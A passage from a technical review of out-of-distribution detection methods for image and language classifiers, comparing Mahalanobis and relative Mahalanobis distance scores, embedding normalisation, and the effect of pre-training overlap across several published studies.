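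Fine-tuning removed RMD's advantage on images and on CLINC. With the fine-tuned ViT, RMD scored more than a point below MD, and it was also about a point lower on the reverse test, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 (98.82% versus 99.87%). Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning on labelled data makes most of the features informative, which leaves little shared noise to cancel. They did not test this, but it fits the arithmetic of the simulation. The gains from the two June 2021 papers are therefore not additive. A team that has fine-tuned a ViT, as Fort and colleagues recommend, has no reason on this evidence to prefer RMD for images.

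The table omits the results for BiT, the pretrained ResNet, because one pair of them is doubtful. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, Ren and colleagues report 81.37% for MD and 84.60% for RMD both before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes every parameter of the network, so two exact matches are very unlikely, and one row is probably a copy of the other. Fort and colleagues measured 81.71% with MD for the same model after fine-tuning, which suggests that the fine-tuned row is genuine. If so, Ren and colleagues' claim that BiT was the best untuned network on this test is unsupported.

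### When to stop training

On the bacteria data, MD's performance depended heavily on when training stopped. With the convolutional network, its AUROC rose to 66.19% after 50,000 steps, when the classifier's test accuracy was 82.20%. By step 500,000, the accuracy had risen to 85.71% but the AUROC had dropped to 53.10%. RMD improved along with the accuracy and then levelled off. Fine-tuning BERT produced a similar pattern, with MD peaking early at 77.49% and ending at 55.87%, while RMD ended at 72.04%.

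This explains why the two papers report different results for MD on the same benchmark. Fort and colleagues used validation outliers to choose the best checkpoint for each score and got 77.49%, whereas Ren and colleagues used the last checkpoint and got 55.87%. Fort and colleagues also list a classification accuracy of 89.84% beside the 77.49%. Ren and colleagues report that test accuracy was only 83.97% when MD peaked, so the 89.84% and 77.49% probably come from different checkpoints, and a user could not have had both at once.

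A team with representative outliers could stop training early and do better with MD than with RMD. RMD is the safer choice for a team that has only accuracy to go by, because accuracy keeps rising while MD gets worse. But RMD's largest advertised gain, about 15 points on the bacteria, is measured against MD at the last checkpoint. The convolutional network gained about three points over MD's peak.

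Neither paper improved much on the 2019 likelihood ratio, which scored 75.5% on the same bacteria, also with validation outliers for tuning. Fort and colleagues give the previous best as 66%, which is the score for MSP, and omit the likelihood ratio. Their pretrained transformer beat MSP by eleven points but the likelihood ratio by only about two, and RMD scored lower than the likelihood ratio.

### Language models

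Summarisation and translation models have no classes, so RMD needs a different definition for them. Ren, Luo and colleagues, again including Lakshminarayanan, gave one in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022). They fit one Gaussian to the embeddings of the training texts and a background Gaussian to those of a large general collection, such as web pages. The score is a text's distance from the first Gaussian minus its distance from the second. A negative score means the text resembles the training domain more than it resembles text in general. Unlike the 2021 version, this one needs data from outside the task.

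Their summarisation model, trained on BBC articles, sometimes summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". Perplexity, the usual measure of how unsure a language model is of its output, had an AUROC of only 42.4% at detecting articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, because it tended to be slightly lower on them than on BBC articles. Using embeddings of the input articles, MD scored 65.1% and RMD 82.8%. On forum posts and dialogues, which are much less like news, RMD scored above 99%.

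In translation, RMD improved on MD for most kinds of text but failed on legal documents, with an AUROC of 38.9%. Every other method did poorly there too. Ren, Luo and colleagues point out that the legal texts shared more of their individual words with the training data than any other test set did.

A binary classifier trained to distinguish the embeddings of the two collections often did better than RMD, scoring 99.7% on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. But RMD gave near-OOD texts intermediate scores, while the classifier gave near and far outliers similar scores. Intermediate scores are useful to an operator who would accept a summary of another publisher's news but not of a chat log.

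### Embedding length

Later tests on many more image models showed that RMD corrects only part of what is wrong with MD. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) ran both scores on 44 ImageNet classifiers with five sets of outliers. The FPR95, the share of outliers missed when 95% of ID images pass, varied widely between models of similar accuracy, and they traced this to the lengths of the embeddings.

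If the embeddings of a class followed a Gaussian in hundreds of dimensions, their lengths would be nearly the same, just as the squared distances in the simulation stayed close to 1,024. In many models the lengths vary far more, both within and between classes. Short embeddings then get low distances whether or not the image is familiar. Simple synthetic images, such as a plain black square, often produce short embeddings because they contain nothing to activate the network, so they can score as familiar.

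The remedy is to divide every embedding by its own length before fitting the Gaussians and computing distances. For SwinV2-B, a transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, this cut the share of missed outliers from 58.2% to 31.3% on NINCO, a set of photographs cleared of ImageNet classes. RMD without normalisation missed 48.2%. The averages over all 44 models and five outlier sets were:

| Score | Outliers missed, original embeddings | Outliers missed, normalised embeddings |
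|---|---|---|
| MD | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| RMD | 41.8% | 38.9% |

Normalising the embeddings to equal length improved MD by more than seven points, compared with less than one for the subtraction. Normalisation also improved RMD in 39 of the 44 models, but plain MD was then better on average than RMD. The models that didn't benefit were mainly ViTs trained with a particular recipe of augmentation and regularisation, whose embedding lengths already caused few problems.

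### Which models benefit

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, used the same definition of RMD as the 2021 paper and the same five outlier sets as Müller and Hein. RMD missed fewer outliers than MD for 15 of their 22 models. The gains were largest for models not fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, the ID dataset in these tests. For a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, RMD cut the average share of missed outliers from 53.2% to 39.8%, and for EVA02, another transformer, from 56.5% to 36.7%. After the same ViT was fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, RMD did slightly worse than MD, missing 37.6% against 35.7%. The 2021 paper found the same pattern on a much smaller task.

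DINOv2, a ViT trained without labels, is an exception. It was also not fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, yet RMD raised its share of missed outliers from 33.8% to 41.4%. A lack of fine-tuning is therefore not enough to predict that RMD will help.

Janiak and colleagues also found that the untuned ViT got its best results mainly from the directions with the smallest variance, the reverse of what Ren and colleagues had seen in their Wide ResNet. This is evidence against keeping only the highest-variance directions as a general rule. It is a weaker objection to RMD, which cancels any direction along which the classes do not differ, whatever its variance.

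They propose normalising embeddings partially, by an amount chosen for each model from ID data alone. With MD, this improved the average only slightly, from 37.6% to 37.2%. Among the models they tested, normalised RMD was level with normalised MD, at 37.5%, so MD's clear lead in Müller and Hein's results may depend on the choice of models.

### Using the distances to all classes

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, start from the normalised MD and add information that the distance to the nearest class leaves out. An ID image usually lies close to one class and far from all the others, so its distances to the classes vary a great deal. An outlier tends to be fairly far from every class, and its distances vary less. With $d_c$ for the distance to class $c$, their score is

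$$\mathrm{confidence}(x) = -\min_c d_c(x) + \alpha \, \mathrm{Var}_c\big[d_c(x)\big]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the variance. On ImageNet, averaged over three networks and five outlier sets, MD had an AUROC of 80.24%, normalised MD 87.75% and MahaVar 88.64%. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and a ResNet-18, the last two scored 82.75% and 83.80%. Most of the improvement over MD thus came from the normalisation. The variance term needs a validation set to choose $\alpha$, and it added only 0.30 points for ViT-B on ImageNet. Kim and Yoon attribute this to the network's 768 dimensions, which are too few for 1,000 class means to lie at equal distances from one another. They describe RMD but leave it out of their main comparisons, so their results do not show whether the variance term does better than the subtraction.

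## Later tests and objections

### Classes already seen in pre-training

Fort and colleagues' 96% AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 measures how well the network detects new classes only if CIFAR-10's classes were new to it. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2022) counted over 1,000 classes in ImageNet-21k that overlap with CIFAR-10. The ViT had therefore already learned from its pre-training labels to tell cats and trucks from other things, which may partly explain the high AUROC.

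To test detection without this overlap, Hendrycks and colleagues built Species, a set of over 700,000 photographs of more than a thousand species, none of which is a class in ImageNet-21k. Using three networks trained on a cleaned version of ImageNet-21k, they measured how well MSP and MaxLogit separated that dataset's validation images from Species. The ViT averaged an AUROC of 53.7% with MSP and 61.9% with MaxLogit. A ResNet did slightly better, at 54.6% and 63.2%. On mammals, the ViT scored below 50%, the level of random guessing, with both methods.

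Besides the overlap, this test differed from Fort and colleagues' in several ways. The ID set was ImageNet-21k, so the detector had to distinguish a new salamander from thousands of known classes, including other salamanders. The team did not fine-tune the networks on a smaller task, a step that had mattered a great deal on CIFAR. They also left out MD, the best score on CIFAR. MSP is a weak choice with so many classes because, as they explain, a classifier may divide its probability among several similar classes even when the image is familiar. The Species results show that a ViT has no advantage over a ResNet with the two scores the team used, but they don't show how a fine-tuned ViT with MD would handle classes missing from its pre-training.

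In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 images from Species and, excluding unclear cases, found objects from the 1,000 ImageNet-1k classes in 57% of them. Most of the fungi, for example, fit the ImageNet class "mushroom". Because ImageNet-1k is a subset of ImageNet-21k, these images are doubtful outliers in Hendrycks and colleagues' test too. But this overlap cannot explain all the low scores, because fungi were among the groups that the ViT detected best, at 76.1% with MaxLogit.

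### Whether familiarity helps

The overlap objection assumes that an outlier is easier to reject if its class appeared in the pre-training data. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, found that whether this is true depends on the kind of pre-training. They froze small ViTs pre-trained on ImageNet-1k and trained only a new final layer to classify CIFAR-100. The familiar outliers were held-out ImageNet photographs from classes not in CIFAR-100. All the AUROCs below use MSP.

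| Pre-training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, ImageNet outliers | AUROC, CIFAR-10 outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 75.73% | 89.54% | 75.68% |
| DINO (no labels) | 76.49% | 56.62% | 73.29% |
| iBOT (no labels) | 78.45% | 55.51% | 74.42% |

The three networks are about equally good at classification and at detecting CIFAR-10 outliers. On ImageNet outliers, the network pre-trained with labels leads by more than 30 points. Miyai and colleagues explain that labels pull each pre-training class into a compact cluster, outside the regions that the new classifier assigns to its own classes. Without labels, images of one class scatter, and some fall inside those regions. They illustrate this explanation with a sketch but do not measure it directly.

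The frozen embeddings still contained the information needed to reject the outliers. When the team ignored the classifier and scored each image by its distance to nearby CIFAR-100 training embeddings, DINO's AUROC rose from 56.62% to 100%. Part of that gain may come from image quality, since CIFAR images are blurred when enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels a side, unlike ImageNet photographs. With Caltech-101, a collection of ordinary photographs, as the in-distribution set, switching to the distance score raised DINO's AUROC only from 94.73% to 97.89%.

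Miyai and colleagues also disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about whether CIFAR-10 is familiar. They count an outlier as familiar only if it resembles the pre-training data in both class and appearance, and they treat CIFAR images as unfamiliar because of their low resolution. Hendrycks and colleagues go by class alone. The table gives some support to the stricter definition, because pre-training with labels beat DINO by only about two points on CIFAR-10 outliers. However, these networks were frozen, whereas Fort and colleagues fine-tuned every parameter of their ViT on CIFAR-100, which could have taught it to connect small, blurred images with what it had learned from sharp ones. Settling the matter would require removing the overlapping classes from ImageNet-21k, repeating the pre-training and running the CIFAR test again.

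### A cleaned set of outliers

Bitterwolf and colleagues later built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which has 5,879 photographs in 64 classes. They checked every image by hand for objects from ImageNet-1k. Pre-training greatly improved detection on this set. With MD, a ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k missed 27.5% of the outliers at the threshold that passes 95% of ID images, while the same architecture trained only on ImageNet-1k missed 60.0%. They tested combinations of 11 scores and more than twenty networks, and the pre-trained ViT with MD did best.

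NINCO was cleaned of ImageNet-1k classes, but the team found that 55 of its 64 classes overlap with ImageNet-21k (five of those cases are unclear). The other nine include cupcakes, waffles, high heels and fireworks. On those nine classes, the pre-trained ViT with MD missed 31.7% and the other ViT missed 56.6%, so most of the benefit remained.

The team reports no substantial difference between the two groups of classes, but their figures for six architectures suggest that whether the groups differ depends on the score. The table shows by how many percentage points pre-training on ImageNet-21k reduced the share of outliers missed. A negative number means pre-training made detection worse.

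| Network | MD, 9 new classes | MD, 55 overlapping | MSP, 9 new classes | MSP, 55 overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 24.9 | 33.8 | 13.5 | 18.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.3 | 14.2 | 12.7 | 18.3 |
| BiT | 42.3 | 32.1 | 4.5 | 12.1 |
| DeiT3-B | 16.3 | 9.1 | −2.5 | 6.8 |
| Swin V2-B | 18.8 | −1.8 | 6.1 | 20.9 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 3.5 | −1.1 | 14.1 | 14.6 |

With MSP, all six networks gained more on the overlapping classes, as expected if the overlap objection is right, but with MD, five of the six gained more on the new classes. The exception was the ViT, the architecture that Fort and colleagues used, but even its gain carried over by about three-quarters to the new classes. Nine classes are a small sample, and they may be easier or harder than the rest. Still, this is the most direct evidence here that pre-training helps MD in ways other than teaching the network the outliers in advance.

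A larger comparison shows that overlap can strongly affect MSP's results. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) plots AUROC against accuracy for 54 ImageNet classifiers, using outliers from ImageNet-OOD, a set of ImageNet-21k images whose classes do not overlap with ImageNet-1k. For the best ViT and ConvNeXt models, pre-training on ImageNet-21k sharply raised AUROC with almost no change in accuracy. The pre-training data contained the source of the test images as well as their classes. Only one of NINCO's 64 classes comes from ImageNet-21k, so NINCO is the fairer test.

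### Which pre-training works

More pre-training data does not automatically give a better detector. Müller and Hein (2024), in *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, compared 296 ViTs that classify ImageNet-1k. The strongest detectors on NINCO combined ImageNet-21k pre-training with MD, and the best missed fewer than 30% of the outliers. Models that started from CLIP, which learned from far more images, did much worse with MD even at similar accuracy. CLIP's training compares the directions of embeddings but not their lengths, and Müller and Hein suggest that the resulting structure does not suit MD.

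They also confirmed that fine-tuning helps. MD worked better after fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k for every ImageNet-21k model they checked, although a few of the models missed only about 40% of NINCO's outliers even before fine-tuning.

Some detectors that do well on NINCO fail on much easier inputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues created 17 kinds of synthetic image, such as plain black frames, stripes and noise, which a camera fault might produce. Their best ViT with MD rejected nearly all of them, but a pre-trained ConvNeXt with MD accepted every black, white and grey frame as familiar. Müller and Hein traced much of the problem in ViTs pre-trained on ImageNet-21k to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Most models they fine-tuned at a rate of 0.01 rejected almost all the synthetic images. At 0.03, every model accepted at least 30% of them, and some of these models were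 among the most accurate classifiers in the study, so a user could not have detected the problem from accuracy. Stanislav Fort found in 2022 that small, deliberate changes to an image can also fool detectors of this kind.

### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues object to the whole approach of detecting outliers with a classifier trained on ID data. They argue that no change of score can repair it. For scores based on embeddings, such as MD, the argument runs as follows:

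1. A classifier has a reason to learn only the features that separate its own classes.
2. An outlier may share those features with a known class, and then no score computed from the embedding can tell them apart.
3. Even if some features do distinguish the outlier, which ones they are depends on the outlier. A score fitted to ID data alone cannot know which features to weight.

Their simplest example supports the first two steps. They trained a small ResNet to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then used dogs as the outliers. The task didn't require the network to learn how dogs differ from cats, and the embeddings of the two overlapped almost completely. MD had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. But with only three classes and no pre-training, the example is close to the worst case for a detector.

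For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues used two ResNets and two ViTs trained on ImageNet-1k. They trained a linear "oracle" classifier to separate ID images from outliers, using labelled embeddings of both, which a real detector would not have. On the harder outlier sets, even the oracle made errors on held-out images. Li and colleagues call these errors irreducible for any method that uses the same embeddings. That claim is too strong, because the oracle's boundary is flat. A curved boundary, like those MD produces, might separate some of the images that the oracle confuses, so the oracle's error is a useful estimate but not a proven limit.

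### Choosing the features

The evidence for the third step is stronger. Li and colleagues used the outliers to find the most useful set of directions in the embedding and computed MD only in those directions. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the ViTs, it nearly closed the gap between MD and the oracle, so these networks had learned most of the relevant features and MD was failing to pick them out. The best directions also differed between outlier sets. When the team chose directions for ImageNet-OOD with a small ViT, detection improved on that set but worsened significantly on photographs of textures and of plants and animals.

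A one-dimensional example from the same paper shows that this is hard to avoid because the best rule for one kind of outlier can be the worst for another. In the example, ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and outliers follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A detector built only from ID data can do little except measure distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 85%. Someone who knew where the outliers lay would treat larger values as more suspect and reach about 92%. But if the outliers had a mean of −2 instead, that second rule would score about 8%, while distance from 0 would still score about 85%.

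In general, ranking inputs by the probability that they are outliers is the same as ranking them by the ratio

$$\frac{p(x \mid \mathrm{OOD})}{p(x \mid \mathrm{ID})}$$

A model of the in-distribution (ID) data supplies only the denominator of the likelihood ratio between outliers and ID data. Relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) also uses a ratio, but it fits both Gaussians to the ID training data, so the ratio adds no information about the outliers. Li and colleagues therefore claim that RMD cannot identify the relevant features. On ImageNet-OOD, RMD improved on Mahalanobis distance (MD) for the ResNets, but for ViTs it made almost no difference or did slightly worse.

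RMD did better on NINCO. Among Bitterwolf and colleagues' transformers without extra pre-training, it reduced the share of missed outliers from 60.0% to 57.1% for the ViT and from 64.0% to 59.4% for DeiT3. They found that RMD was the best score, or close to the best, for most of their models. So RMD does help some ViTs, but its gains are much smaller than those Li and colleagues obtained by using the outliers to choose features.

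### Uncertainty about the label

Scores based on the classifier's output, such as MSP, have a different weakness. Li and colleagues point out that these scores measure doubt about which label is right, not whether any label is right. An ImageNet photograph that shows a desk, a keyboard and a mouse has several correct labels, so its top probability is low even though the image is ordinary. When Li and colleagues compared only such photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 0.6.

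They also give an example of the opposite error, in which networks are confident about outliers. Several scores did no better than chance on the "striped" images in a collection of textures. But Bitterwolf and colleagues had already noted that the striped images often show zebras. This weakens the example, because zebra is an ImageNet class and a network that confidently labels those images "zebra" is right.

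### The reply from pre-training

Part of this argument does not apply to pretrained networks. A ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-21k has learned to separate thousands of classes besides the ones in its final task, so its training encouraged features that distinguish a dog from a cat even if the task includes only cats. Li and colleagues accept this, writing that extensive pre-training over many classes "generally leads to improved performance" and that including examples similar to the outliers makes the problem less severe.

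They argue that scale does not remove the problem. Across 12 models of increasing size, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD shrank very slowly, and it was still above 5% for the largest, a giant ViT trained with DINOv2 on internet-scale data. The best practical score also stayed well below the oracle at every size. Users still benefited considerably from larger models. With MaxLogit, the share of outliers missed fell from 80.4% for a ResNet-50 to 44.8% for the giant ViT. DINOv2 uses no labels, and labelled pre-training did better in most of the comparisons above, so results for the giant ViT may understate what pre-training can achieve.

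The best ViT with MD missed 98% of the photographs of Galápagos fur seals, one of NINCO's hardest classes, and often confused them with ImageNet's sea lions. ImageNet-21k has a class for fur seals, and a ViT trained to classify ImageNet-21k labelled 92% of the same photographs correctly. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that it is possible to tell the two animals apart. Pre-training had covered the distinction, but the detector built on the fine-tuned network did not use it. This counts against the simplest form of the overlap objection, since seeing a class in pre-training did not guarantee detecting it.

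Fort and colleagues used a few known outliers to train an extra class in the classifier, which directly teaches it which features matter. Li and colleagues tested whether the benefit extends to other outliers. They trained a ResNet on two known classes, keyboard and porcupine, with cups and skyscrapers as the outliers. It then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject the near-OOD outliers, hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The network was small and had no broad pre-training, so a pretrained ViT might generalise further.
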